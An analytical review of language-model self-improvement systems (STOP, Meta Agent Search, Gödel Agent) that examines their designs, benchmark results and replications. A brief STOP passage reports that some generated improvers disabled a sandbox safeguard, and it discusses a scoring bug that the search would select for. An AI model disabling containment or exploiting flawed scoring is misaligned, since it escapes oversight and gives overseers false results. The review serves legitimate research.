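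The transfer test doesn't settle whether $I_4$ is better than the seed at rewriting improvers, because all five problems ask for ordinary algorithms. An improver differs from these in that it contains prompts with other code inside them, and its effect depends on how a language model responds. A direct test would give the seed and $I_4$ the same improver to rewrite, under the same budget, and compare the meta-utility of the results. Zelikman and colleagues list as a limitation that meta-utility measures an improver's quality only indirectly.

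The obvious alternative is to score an improver on the improvers it writes, but this leads in a circle. Those improvers would need scores too, based on the improvers they write in turn. An appendix to the paper breaks the circle with a biased coin. It uses a maximiser $M$, which is like an improver but needs no starting program, and writes $\tilde{u}(M)$ for the average score of the task programs that $M$ produces. If the coin lands heads with probability $\lambda$, the new score $u^{\lambda}$ has the expected value

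$$\mathbb{E}[u^{\lambda}(M)] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde{u}(M)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[u^{\lambda}(M')]$$

where $M'$ is the maximiser that $M$ writes when it aims for a high $u^{\lambda}$. On heads, $M$ works on the tasks and the process stops. On tails, $M$ writes $M'$, and the coin decides what that one does. The process lasts $1/\lambda$ steps on average, so with $\lambda = 0.25$ a typical score reflects about three generations of rewriting followed by one attempt at the tasks. The definition looks circular but works in the same way as a recursive program, which calls itself until it reaches a stopping condition. It rewards exactly the ability in question. It also costs more to evaluate than $\hat{u}$, which is the measure that STOP uses.

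### An accuracy of more than 1000%

Any such score can be wrong if the code that computes it has a flaw. An early version of the parity utility divided the number of predictions that matched the true labels by the number of labels. STOP then produced code that returned its predictions in an array of a different shape, and the reported accuracy rose above 1000%.

The likely cause is how NumPy, the Python library that counted the matches, compares arrays of different shapes. If the predictions form a column and the labels form a row, NumPy compares every prediction with every label. With 20 of each, it makes 400 comparisons. About half match by chance, and dividing those roughly 200 matches by 20 labels gives an accuracy of about 1000%. The published scoring code flattens both arrays before it compares them.

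A score of 1000% is obviously an error, but a bug that raised a score from 60% to 75% would have been much harder to notice. STOP would also have selected for that bug in every later round. In a separate safety check, fewer than 1% of the improvers that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote disabled a safeguard meant to contain generated code.

### The title and the disclaimer

The paper's full title calls the method "Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation", but Zelikman and colleagues write in the abstract that "this is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model stays the same. They repeat the point in their introduction and ethics statement, where they describe the work as a small advance and say they don't believe its scaffolds are better than those experts write by hand.

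The paper's list of contributions is bolder than its abstract and includes a demonstration that the system "can successfully recursively improve itself". STOP does run recursively, and with GPT-4 its improvers got better at writing parity programs. The experiments don't show whether they also got better at improving themselves. The abstract's disclaimer concerns the language model's fixed weights, whose importance is disputed, and doesn't mention this gap.

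### The verdicts

STOP meets the criterion of **meta-level change**. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes that a system is recursive if a change it keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. STOP does this because $I_1$ writes $I_2$, and *Dalek* (2026) calls it a minimal form of the recursive loop. This was unusual and remained so. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which surveys 45 systems, reports that the part that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. The declines with GPT-3.5 don't count against this verdict because the criterion concerns structure, not quality.

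STOP meets the **persistence** criterion because each improver is source code that anyone can save and run again. The improver from round four worked on new problems without further changes, and every round builds on the one before. STOP discards the parity programs after scoring them, but it uses them only to measure the improver.

The Self-Taught Optimizer partly meets the **generality** criterion. The improved improver kept a clear advantage on most of the five new problems, but all five are small algorithmic puzzles that a computer can score quickly. Robeyns and colleagues later criticised this narrowness. Zelikman and colleagues left out SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, partly because scoring every candidate improver on a whole benchmark would have cost too much. The runs with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral restarted from the seed improver, so they don't show whether GPT-4's improvers would help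 another model.

The paper does include a theorem about generalisation. If $D$ contains enough tasks drawn at random, an improver's average score on them will be close to its expected score on new tasks from the same source. For improvers of at most $l$ characters from an alphabet $\Sigma$, the gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, smaller than

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(l \ln|\Sigma| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

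With 2,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, the bound requires more than 900,000 tasks to keep $\epsilon$ down to 0.1. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer tasks might be enough in practice. But the parity experiment used five copies of one task, so the theorem doesn't show that the result generalizes, and the evidence for generality comes from the transfer table.

**STOP partly meets the autonomy criterion.** Within a run, it proposes, tests and selects every change without human help. People chose the problem, wrote the utility, capped the number of calls and fixed the number of rounds. They also repaired the scoring function when it broke, and tried several versions of the seed prompt before keeping the one that led GPT-4 to the most novel proposals.

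**Sustained returns: partly met.** The GPT-4 result nearly meets this criterion, because held-out scores rose on average over repeated runs and a swap test favoured the later improvers. But Chen and colleagues class the outcome of that test as mixed, since the improvers got worse with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The GPT-4 result covers three rounds on one problem and measures skill at improving parity programs, so it can't show that the later gains came from the improver getting better at rewriting itself. The seed improver might have done just as well if it had made all three rewrites.

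The rewrites themselves also suggest diminishing returns. Zelikman and colleagues observed that changes tended to become smaller and less creative over the rounds, with later ones mostly adding features such as caching to an existing idea. They give one counterexample from a run of ten rounds. In the seventh round, the improver began to switch at random between refining its best programs and exploring new ones, and in the eighth it added a counter to decide which was working better.

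## August 2024: Meta Agent Search designs new agents but not a new designer

Each run of Meta Agent Search produces a collection of new agents for a benchmark, but the designer stays exactly as Hu and colleagues wrote it. STOP, by contrast, rewrites its designer and discards the task programs that the designer produces. Hu and colleagues call the wider research area Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), and later papers often use that abbreviation for Meta Agent Search itself.

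### One round of the search

A run begins with an archive of human-designed agents and their scores. The archive for the ARC puzzles had five. The simplest has the model reason step by step. The self-consistency agent does this several times and combines the answers. Of the other three, one has the model revise its answer after criticism, another has it stage a debate between assigned roles, and the third has it collect deliberately varied answers before choosing a final answer.

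The designer is GPT-4. Its prompt contains a description of the benchmark, some supporting code and the whole archive of earlier agents, with instructions to learn from them and propose an "interestingly new" one. GPT-4 replies with an explanation, a name and a Python function called `forward`, which takes a question and returns an answer.

GPT-4 then reviews its own proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it isn't new enough, and looks for bugs. In the second it checks the code against a list of typical mistakes compiled by Hu and colleagues. The system then runs the agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and can try up to five times to fix it. The system adds the agent and its score to the archive, even if the score is low, and starts the next round.

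```python
archive = score_all(known_agents)
for n in range(30):
    forward = design(archive)            # GPT-4 writes a new agent
    forward = review_novelty(forward, archive)
    forward = review_mistakes(forward)
    score = test_and_repair(forward)     # up to five repairs
    archive.append((forward, score))
```

GPT-4 can write almost anything inside `forward`, including prompts, roles, loops and any number of model calls. It can't edit the loop above, so the functions `design`, `review_novelty`, `review_mistakes` and `test_and_repair` are the same in round 30 as in round 1, and only the archive is different. It also can't edit the supporting framework, which is under 100 lines of code that sends requests to the model and formats the replies.

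### Eight puzzles instead of five

For the ARC experiment, Hu and colleagues used only easy puzzles with grids of at most 5×5 cells. The search ran for 25 rounds, with 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for testing. GPT-4 designed the agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The best new agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles (about eight), against 8.0% (about five) for the best hand-designed agent, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

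The winning agent drafts five programs and keeps those that reproduce at least one of the puzzle's examples. It then collects comments from a simulated human reviewer and from experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity, revises each program up to three times, and combines the best three. Hu and colleagues trace this feedback system to ideas that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, and the pattern of drafting, revising and combining to round 3.

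The published code suggests that the feedback matters less than the design implies. To remove repetition, the code splits all the comments into words and puts them in a Python set, which also loses their order. The model that revises the program therefore gets a jumble of words instead of the comments. The words may still help it, but much of the gain could come from drafting several programs and testing them.

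Choosing the winner by test accuracy also inflates its 13.7% score. Hu and colleagues ran every new agent on the 60 test puzzles and chose the top three by accuracy, so the test set was no longer held out. If all 25 agents had a true success rate of 10%, the best would still score about 13% by luck, treating the five attempts at each puzzle as independent.

### The larger gains, and what they cost

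The results on the four question-answering benchmarks are stronger. One of these benchmarks, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects. Each search ran for 30 rounds and had its own archive, which began with two more hand-designed agents. One states the principles behind a question before answering, and the other first chooses an expert role. Hu and colleagues also compared the results with an earlier method that rewrites only the prompt.

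| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt rewriting | Meta Agent Search | Gain over hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 13.6 |
| MGSM (%) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 14.4 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 3.7 |
| GPQA (%) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 3.0 |

Hu and colleagues don't say whether they chose these agents by validation or test score. With about 800 test answers per agent, picking the top test scorer among 30 equally good agents would add roughly 3.5 points through luck. That is far less than the gains on DROP and MGSM, but it could account for the whole gain on MMLU or GPQA.

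A run cost about $300 on these benchmarks and about $500 on ARC. Most of the money paid for GPT-3.5 calls to test the new agents, not GPT-4 calls to design them.

Another experiment makes the MGSM result harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues repeated the searches with an empty archive, so GPT-4 had no hand-designed agents to copy. The MGSM score rose to 67.5%, while the other three scores fell slightly. They suggest that GPT-4 explored more widely without familiar patterns to follow. The rise could also be chance variation between searches, which the paper's confidence intervals don't cover. Either way, removing the starting agents changed the MGSM score by 14.1 points, almost exactly as much as the gain the paper reports.

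### Agents on unfamiliar tasks and models

Hu and colleagues took the three best MGSM agents and ran them unchanged on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best of them beat the best hand-designed agent by 25.9 points (69.5% against 43.6%). On GSM-Hard the margin was 13.2 points (31.2% against 18.0%). Both benchmarks closely resemble the original task, since MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems and GSM-Hard puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems. On two easier mathematics benchmarks the margins were only 4.1 and 2.6 points.

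The transfer to reading comprehension is more impressive. All three mathematics agents scored above 70 on DROP, where no hand-designed agent exceeded 65.8. On MMLU, one of the three beat the best hand-designed agent by about a point. On GPQA, all three scored below the best hand-designed agent.

The ARC agents also kept some of their advantage when run on other models. With Claude Sonnet, one solved 48.3% of the puzzles, against 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent. Two of the nine combinations of agent and new model scored below the best hand-designed agent, although Hu and colleagues write that their agents "consistently outperform" the hand-designed ones across models. Both of those combinations used the agent that had been best with GPT-3.5.

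### Does a growing archive change the designer?

The argument for calling Meta Agent Search recursive starts from how language models work. A model's behaviour depends on its prompt as well as its weights, and the designer's prompt includes the archive. If $A_t$ is the archive after round $t$ and $\Pi$ is the fixed designer, the next agent is a random draw

$$f_{t+1} \sim \Pi(\,\cdot \mid A_t)$$

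Each new agent changes $A_t$, which changes the probabilities of all later designs. GPT-4 could learn from thirty scored examples which tricks work, and so become a better designer without any change to its code. Hu and colleagues describe this as using in-context learning to "learn to learn", and the stepping stones in the ARC run look like an example.

But in Yang's notation the archive is part of the experience $D$ that the improvement operator $\mathcal{I}$ receives, and the operator never changes. Meta Agent Search cannot drop one of its two reviews, use only the better half of the archive, or test promising agents on more questions, even if doing so would work as well or better, because people made those decisions in advance. The archive consists of programs for answering benchmark questions. These may help GPT-4 design the next program, but they don't include an improved method of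 designing agents.

The distinction between code and data can't fully settle whether the designer has changed, because a model can follow text in its prompt much as a computer follows a program. An archive of advice on how to design agents might substantially change the designer's method. The practical question is whether Meta Agent Search's archive improves later designs, which an experiment can answer.

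### The designer did better without its own earlier work

In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) ran three versions of the search that differed only in which agents they gave the designer. The full-archive version follows Hu and colleagues. The starting-agents version gives GPT-4 only the seven hand-designed agents in every round, so no design can build on an earlier one. The best-seven version gives it the seven highest-scoring agents found so far. Each version ran three times for 30 rounds, with the same pairing of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. El and colleagues chose the final agents by their scores on the search questions, then tested them on new questions.

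| Test score | Best hand-designed agent | Full archive | Starting agents only | Best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (%) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (%) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (%) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The full archive did worse than the starting agents alone on all four benchmarks. The differences are small except on MGSM, where scores varied by several points between runs, and there were only three runs. But if later designs had benefited much from earlier ones, the full archive should have been ahead. GPT-4 may well have combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 in the ARC run, as Hu and colleagues describe, but without a comparison run, nobody can tell whether 25 fresh attempts would have found something just as good.

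The table is also a partial replication. With the full archive, the gain over the best hand-designed agent was 7.1 points on DROP and 2.8 on MGSM, well below the original gains of 13.6 and 14.4.

El and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 learns more when it reads only the best earlier designs. The version that read the best seven scored higher on average than the one that read the full archive. It scored slightly higher than the version that read only the starting agents on the questions used in the search, but slightly lower on the test questions. Choosing better designs to read therefore avoids the harm from reading the full archive, but these results don't establish that progress then accumulates.

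### Similar agents and a long wait to break even

A search that produces thirty agents might be worth running even if none is outstanding, provided they're good at different things, because a program could then send each question to the agent most likely to get it right. El and colleagues compared which questions each agent answered correctly and found a lot of overlap, especially in the best-seven version. The full-archive agents looked the most varied, but partly because the similarity measure rates agents that fail often as less alike.

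Combining the agents could still help somewhat. Across three runs of the starting-agents version, 95.3% of the MGSM search questions were solved by at least one of the 90 agents, while the best single agent in a run averaged 56.2%. To benefit from this, the program would need a way to choose an agent that is right on each question. Similar figures for MMLU and GPQA mean much less, since 90 agents guessing among four options would almost certainly include a correct guess.

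El and colleagues also worked out when a search pays for itself. Suppose it costs $F$ to run and yields an agent with accuracy $a$ that costs $c$ per question. If a hand-designed agent has accuracy $a_h$ and costs $c_h$ per question, the new agent gives cheaper correct answers after $n$ questions when

$$\frac{F + nc}{na} < \frac{c_h}{a_h}$$

Suppose the hand-designed agent costs 1 cent per question and is right half the time, so a correct answer costs 2 cents. A new agent that is right 60% of the time at 1.1 cents per question lowers this to about 1.8 cents, and a $300 search pays for itself after 300,000 questions. If the new agent costs 1.3 cents per question, a correct answer costs about 2.2 cents and the search never pays for itself, even though the agent is more accurate.

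The second case was more common, because the new agents tend to make more model calls. Only the starting-agents version broke even, not the full-archive one. It did so after about 15,000 questions, and only on DROP and MMLU. This calculation puts no extra value on accuracy, so someone who badly needs correct answers might still prefer the new agent.

The archive also makes later rounds more expensive, because GPT-4 processes every earlier design again in each round. The cost of designing each new agent rises linearly, so the total design cost grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. In the other two versions, the design cost per round stays about the same.

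### Newer models and simpler rivals

Hu and colleagues expected the gain on GPQA to grow as models gained scientific knowledge. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran the search on GPQA with newer models and found no such trend. With GPT-4o, the search produced agents that scored 44.4%, while self-consistency with five samples scored 54.6%. With GPT-5, the scores were 85.2% and 87.4%, and the search cost $832, compared with $46 for self-consistency.

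The GPT-5 searches often peaked early and then fell back, which Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute to lucky rounds. The features that helped most were forms of self-consistency, which the hand-designed agents already included. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, because the researchers report its best score from several sets of runs. They also cut some searches to between 5 and 15 rounds to save money. The searches on software tasks had only 5 or 10 rounds, so their very poor results are weak evidence of how a full-length search would perform.

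*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares Meta Agent Search with a program that requests 50 unrelated agents and keeps the best, and with a majority vote over several answers, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Meta Agent Search, the 50-agent program and a more elaborate search all chose agents whose accuracy fell by more than 10% between the 2024 problems used for selection and the 2025 problems used for testing. The majority vote fell by only about 5% and beat all three searches on the test.

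The requests for unrelated agents did at least as well as Meta Agent Search, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the two used different models as designers. Retesting the most promising candidates on more questions helped the random search find an agent about as good as a ten-answer majority vote, which needs no designer. A fixed designer can't correct its own testing procedure in this way.

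*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) adapted the search for agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, with mixed results. On one task, twenty rounds produced nothing better than the starting agent. On a second, the best success rate dropped from 36.0% to 33.7% on retesting. On a third, it rose from 46.9% to 49.1%, a gain smaller than the reported uncertainty.

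### The verdicts

The meta-level change criterion is **not met**. The designer writes every agent, and none of those agents writes another. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) makes the same distinction, contrasting this approach with the Darwin Gödel Machine's "stronger requirement" that new agents can make later modifications.

Meta Agent Search **meets** the persistence criterion. Every agent stays in the archive as ordinary source code, can work on new tasks after a restart, and appears in the designer's prompt in all later rounds. The criterion doesn't require earlier agents to help the designer, and El and colleagues' results suggest that they don't.

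Generality is **partly met**. In the original experiments, agents found in a mathematics search kept a clear advantage in reading comprehension, which alone would have met the criterion. In later experiments, however, the AIME agents did worse than a majority vote on new problems from the same competition, and the gains on DROP and MGSM were much smaller in the replication.

The autonomy criterion is **partly met**. GPT-4 proposes and repairs the agents, and the system tests and stores them without human help. People supplied the benchmarks, the starting agents, the list of typical mistakes and the rules of the search. Hu and colleagues also inspected the generated code by hand for safety and chose which agents to report on ARC.

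The sustained returns criterion is **not met**, because fresh starts with the same number of rounds did at least as well as a search that could build on its own results. This verdict applies to the full-archive design. The best-seven version might justify a better verdict, but nobody has shown that it outperforms fresh starts on new questions.

### Claims about agents, caution about recursion

Hu and colleagues made much stronger claims about the agents than about the process that designs them. Their abstract says the agents "greatly outperform" the best hand-designed ones and remain superior across domains and models. The results support this on some benchmarks, but not on GPQA after transfer or on every model in the ARC test. Hu and colleagues were careful about recursion. They note that a search could also improve the designer, since it is itself an agent, but they leave this "higher-order"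 version to future work.

Later researchers mostly treated the fixed designer as a limitation to overcome. *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses one as a control in its experiments. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), including Jeff Clune, the senior author of the Meta Agent Search paper, argue that a fixed designer limits improvement to what its own design allows. Their control, which they say replicates the ADAS approach, had a median score of 0.0 on predicting whether conferences had accepted papers, against 0.710 for a system that could rewrite its designer. The gap exaggerates the weakness of Meta Agent Search, because the control began with a single agent that scored zero for answering in the wrong format, whereas Hu and colleagues' designer began with several working agents to learn from.

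## October 2024: Gödel Agent rewrites itself while running

Gödel Agent is a single Python program that contains both a task agent and a designer, and GPT-4o can edit either while the program runs. STOP keeps only its designer, and Meta Agent Search can change only its task agents. Yin and colleagues removed both restrictions, and they write that an agent of this kind can improve itself "without any limitation". Their experiments show that the program can find better task agents, but there is much less evidence that it gets better at finding them.

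### The update rule

Yin and colleagues call the task agent's method the policy, $\pi$, and the designer the learning algorithm, $I$. In a system with a fixed designer, one round is

$$\pi_{t+1} = I(\pi_t, r_t), \qquad r_t = U(\mathcal{E}, \pi_t)$$

Here $U$ scores the current policy in an environment $\mathcal{E}$, for example by the share of mathematics problems it solves, and $I$ uses the score $r_t$ to write the next policy. $I$ has no subscript because it never changes. People could add a second designer to improve $I$, but the second would itself stay fixed, and a third would only move the problem up a level. Gödel Agent ends this regress by letting the designer rewrite itself:

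$$\pi_{t+1},\, I_{t+1} = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g)$$

As in STOP, $I_t$ is part of what it rewrites. The goal $g$ is a plain-language instruction, such as to solve the given problems as accurately as possible.

STOP rates each improver by the programs it writes. In Gödel Agent, $r_t$ is the score of the policy alone, so a change to $I$ is never scored separately. If GPT-4o damages the designer in round 5, the only sign is that the policies improve more slowly from round 6 onwards, and policy scores vary for many other reasons. The rule also has no acceptance test, so new code replaces the old code whether or not it scores higher.

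### One round

The starting designer consists of two functions that call each other. A decision function sends the current code, the latest score and the goal to GPT-4o, which replies with a list of actions. An action function then carries them out. There are four basic actions:

- **Inspect** reads the program's current code, including the designer.
- **Interact** runs the policy on validation questions and returns the results.
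- **Update** replaces part of the code with new code from GPT-4o.
- **Continue** calls the decision function again, which begins the next round.

Yin and colleagues include an analysis that GPT-4o wrote during a run on MGSM, the multilingual mathematics benchmark. At that point, the policy made a single call to a language model, with instructions to return an integer, and solved 45% of the validation questions. GPT-4o listed likely causes of the errors, such as skipped reasoning steps and ambiguity in the non-English questions. It planned to translate every question into English, add a second call to check the reasoning, and include solved examples in the prompt.

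The program starts with four extra tools. One has GPT-4o reason before it acts, another runs code, a third calls language models, and the fourth catches errors and passes their messages to the next round.

Yin and colleagues stress that their main prompt is unrelated to the benchmark tasks. The prompt doesn't mention the tasks, but it does suggest debate between models, stepping back to general principles, and assigning roles. The hand-designed agents that Gödel Agent is compared against include one built on each of these techniques.

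### Replacing a function in memory

A running Python program can replace one of its own functions in a few lines. This example swaps the function that answers questions for one that takes a vote:

```python
import agent_module

def vote(agent, task):
    replies = [agent.ask(task) for _ in range(5)]
    return most_common(replies)

agent_module.solver = vote   # later calls to solver run vote
```

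In Python, a function's name is a label that points to an object in memory, and the program looks up the label each time it calls the function. The last line moves the label `solver` to the new function. This technique, called monkey patching, sends the next question to `vote` without restarting the program.

The designer's functions have labels too. If GPT-4o rewrites the function that runs a round, the call in progress finishes with the old code, but when it calls the function again for the next round, Python runs the new version. From then on, the rewritten designer makes the changes. If the new code has a fatal bug, there may be no working designer left to fix it.

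Programs that edit their own methods are much older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that stored its problem-solving rules as objects it could modify and test. EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. In Gödel Agent, GPT-4o does this work using benchmark scores.

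### What is left when a run ends

Monkey patching changes the program in memory but not the source file, so the patches disappear when the program stops, and a restart loads the original designer. However, the published algorithm returns the final policy and the final agent code, and both could be saved as text. Yin and colleagues print several of the policies they obtained.

The Gödel Agent paper doesn't describe any run that began with a designer from an earlier run. Each benchmark had six independent cycles of up to 30 rounds, all starting from a policy that has the model reason step by step. Changes carry over from round to round and question to question, but not from one benchmark to the next, so if GPT-4o found a better way to diagnose errors while working on mathematics, the reading comprehension runs would not benefit.

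A later system, *POLARIS*, adapts the approach to small language models. It makes small patches that stay in the policy and apply to new questions, though again within a single benchmark.

### One clear lead and three small ones

In the main experiment, GPT-4o did the rewriting and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. Each cycle used 128 validation questions, and each test used 800 questions. The exception was GPQA, which had 32 validation questions and 166 test questions, with five runs on each test question. Yin and colleagues copied the competing agents' scores from Hu and colleagues' paper instead of running those agents themselves.

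| Benchmark | Starting method | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent | Lead over Meta Agent Search | Approximate 95% interval on each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 1.5 | ±0.9 |
| MGSM (%) | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 10.8 | ±3.4 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 1.3 | ±3.2 |
| GPQA (%) | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 0.3 | ±3.2 |

The margin of error for the difference between two scores is about $\sqrt{2}$ times the margin for either score. On MGSM, that is nearly 5 points, which the lead easily exceeds. The lead on DROP is barely larger than its margin, and the leads on MMLU and GPQA are much smaller than theirs.

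These intervals leave out the variation between runs, which is large for this kind of search. Meta Agent Search's MGSM scores ranged from 41.2% in El and colleagues' replication to 67.5% with an empty archive, and Gödel Agent's 64.2% lies within that range. On DROP, the replication scored 7.5 points below the original, five times Gödel Agent's lead there. So even the MGSM result is weaker evidence of a better method than the table suggests.

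### The winning program takes a majority vote

The best MGSM program is short. It prompts GPT-3.5 for five solutions, with instructions to explain and verify each step and to finish with an integer, and returns the most common answer. It omits the translation step and solved examples that were in GPT-4o's plan.

This is self-consistency, a standard method that Hu and colleagues had already tested on MGSM, where it scored 28.2%. The same basic method therefore appears twice in the results, at 28.2% and 64.2%. The two versions use different prompts and output formats, which can affect scores a great deal. OpenAI warns in its benchmark library, *simple-evals*, that evaluations are sensitive to prompting.

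The policy that scored 45% with a single call supports the same conclusion, since the single-call baseline in the table scored 28.0%. With 128 questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap. A difference in marking could explain it, but that is also not very likely, because the starting prompt scored around 30% in Yin and colleagues' own setup. Most probably GPT-4o found much better wording for a well-known method, which improves accuracy but doesn't make a new kind of agent. Running the old self-consistency prompt in the same code would have shown how much of the gain came from the wording.

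The other winning programs are variations on the same idea. The DROP program collects answers from three roles, including a "historical context analyst", and takes a vote. The MMLU program puts solved examples before the question, and one of these examples is leftover placeholder text, with "Lorem Ipsum?" as the question and A as the correct answer.

Yin and colleagues describe the GPQA program as highly diverse and based on role prompts. The printed code uses one role, "science professor", and requests five answers at temperature 0, which makes them nearly identical. Voting among them can't improve accuracy much, which fits the small gain on GPQA.

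### The unrestricted version called a stronger model

In a second setting, Yin and colleagues lifted the rule that GPT-3.5 must answer the questions. Scores rose far above all the baselines. They say this was mainly because the program began sending some questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o outscores the restricted Gödel Agent on all four benchmarks. OpenAI reports that the May 2024 version, which Yin and colleagues used as the designer, scored 89.9% on MGSM, 87.2% on MMLU, 49.9% on GPQA and 83.7 on DROP. Its MGSM score is nearly 26 points higher than the agent's. The test conditions differ a little (OpenAI's DROP prompt has three solved examples, Gödel Agent's has one), but not enough to explain a gap of that size.

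Replacing one model's name with another's in the code could therefore produce most of the rise. That edit is sensible if the goal is just correct answers, but it isn't evidence of self-improvement, because GPT-4o already had the extra ability.

### A hundred trials and four missing tools

Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials on MGSM to test reliability. Accuracy dropped temporarily in 92% of them, and 14% ended with a worse policy than they started with. Another 4% broke down, typically because GPT-4o had edited the code that keeps the process going.

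Temporary drops do no harm if the program returns to its best version. Yin and colleagues write on their project page that "regressions are rolled back", but the published algorithm has no rollback step. They prompt GPT-4o to restore the original state when a bug persists, so recovery depends on whether GPT-4o does so. The program finished below its starting point in one trial out of seven, which would be unlikely if it always returned to its best version.

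The failure rate also affects how to read the main table. If each cycle has a 14% chance of ending worse than it began, the probability that at least one of six will is $1 - 0.86^6$, or about 60%. Yin and colleagues do not say how they chose the reported agent from the six cycles. If they took the best one, the method can reach 64.2% with several attempts, but a single run would usually do worse.

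They also removed the four extra tools one at a time and measured the effect on MGSM.

| Missing tool | MGSM score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | |
| Calling language models | 60.4% | −3.8 |
| Running code | 57.1% | −7.1 |
| Reasoning before acting | 50.8% | −13.4 |
| Error handling | 49.4% | −14.8 |

If either of the last two is removed, Gödel Agent scores below the copied result for Meta Agent Search. Its lead depends on parts that people wrote, and GPT-4o did not write adequate replacements when they were missing. Yin and colleagues say that the first two tools have minimal impact because the program can build them itself. That may be right, but a loss of 7.1 points is larger than Gödel Agent's lead on any benchmark except MGSM.

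### A search program for the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. In one run, the starting policy prompted a language model for the answer, and six attempts to improve it failed. GPT-4o then wrote an ordinary search program to replace the language model, and the program solved every puzzle.

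This works easily because the puzzle is small. The program first picks an ordered pair of numbers and an operation, which it can do in $12 \times 4 = 48$ ways. With three numbers left, it has $6 \times 4 = 24$ choices, and with two left, it has $2 \times 4 = 8$. That makes at most $48 \times 24 \times 8 = 9{,}216$ sequences, which a computer can check almost instantly.

This is the paper's best example of what a designer can achieve when it can rewrite code as well as prompts. But GPT-4o only had to change the policy. Meta Agent Search could have produced the same program, since its fixed designer can also write almost anything inside an agent's main function.

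In several other runs, GPT-4o kept the language model and improved the code around it. Checking answers with code added more than 10 points, and trying again with additional data added more than 15. GPT-4o also edited the designer, adding detailed error traces and parallel optimisation, improving the logs and removing redundant code.

The starting policy also affected the results. Yin and colleagues tried several, ranging from prompts that deliberately produced answers in the wrong format to tree of thoughts, which explores several partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones. Agents with strong starting policies made small gains and soon levelled off. Those with weak policies gained more, as expected when the first repair is to the answer format, but they took longer and never did better than tree of thoughts.

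### Did rewriting the designer help?

Yin and colleagues describe successful edits to the designer only in the Game of 24, and they don't measure the effect of those edits. Better error traces may well have helped GPT-4o find bugs, but the reported accuracy gains come from changes to the policy, which the original designer might also have made.

To find out, Yin and colleagues would have needed a control run with a frozen designer, ideally followed by a swap test, but they ran neither. Their comparison with Meta Agent Search can't replace these experiments because that system also has different prompts and tools, and an archive.

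The Gödel Agent paper compares the agent with 30 independent random samples that used the starting policy's prompts. The samples stayed around 30% on MGSM while Gödel Agent's accuracy climbed. This makes it unlikely that the climb was just luck from repeated tries, but 30% is a weak baseline, since the starting-agents version in El and colleagues' study reached 51.8% without building on its own work.

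The later edits may also have improved because GPT-4o had a growing history of the program's earlier attempts to read. Like Meta Agent Search's archive, this history could change GPT-4o's proposals without any change to the designer's code. Yin and colleagues identify the history as the main source of cost, but 30 rounds still cost only about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. They attribute the difference to faster convergence, but that can't be the whole reason, since both figures cover 30 rounds.

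The scores may not even guide the edits. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), Melcer and colleagues found that prompt optimisation works about as well with deliberately wrong labels as with correct ones. They attributed the gains to generic instructions and to selection on validation questions. Voting and role prompts are generic improvements that GPT-4o could suggest without seeing any scores. Running Gödel Agent with scrambled feedback would test this.

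### "Without any limitation"

The phrase comes from a figure caption that compares three kinds of agent. It is true in the narrow sense that the agent may edit any part of its Python program. But the prompt instructs GPT-4o not to change the interface of any function, and in the main experiment GPT-4o was not allowed to change the model that answers the questions. The weights of both models stay fixed.

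The abstract's claim of "continuous self-improvement" doesn't fit the results well either. Accuracy fell at some point in nearly every trial, and Yin and colleagues write that in the Game of 24 the program reached a performance limit "without further enhancing its optimization capabilities". They add that current language models make it hard for Gödel Agent to go beyond the best existing algorithms. In their limitations section, they say the experiments are meant to show that recursive self-improvement is feasible. They don't compare the system with the most complex agents people have built.

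On the project page, Yin and colleagues go further than in the paper, describing the improvement as "compounding" and saying that such systems can discover strategies that people never conceived. But the printed programs consist of majority votes, role prompts and an exhaustive search, all old methods. The abstract also lists coding among the domains, though none of the reported benchmarks tests it.

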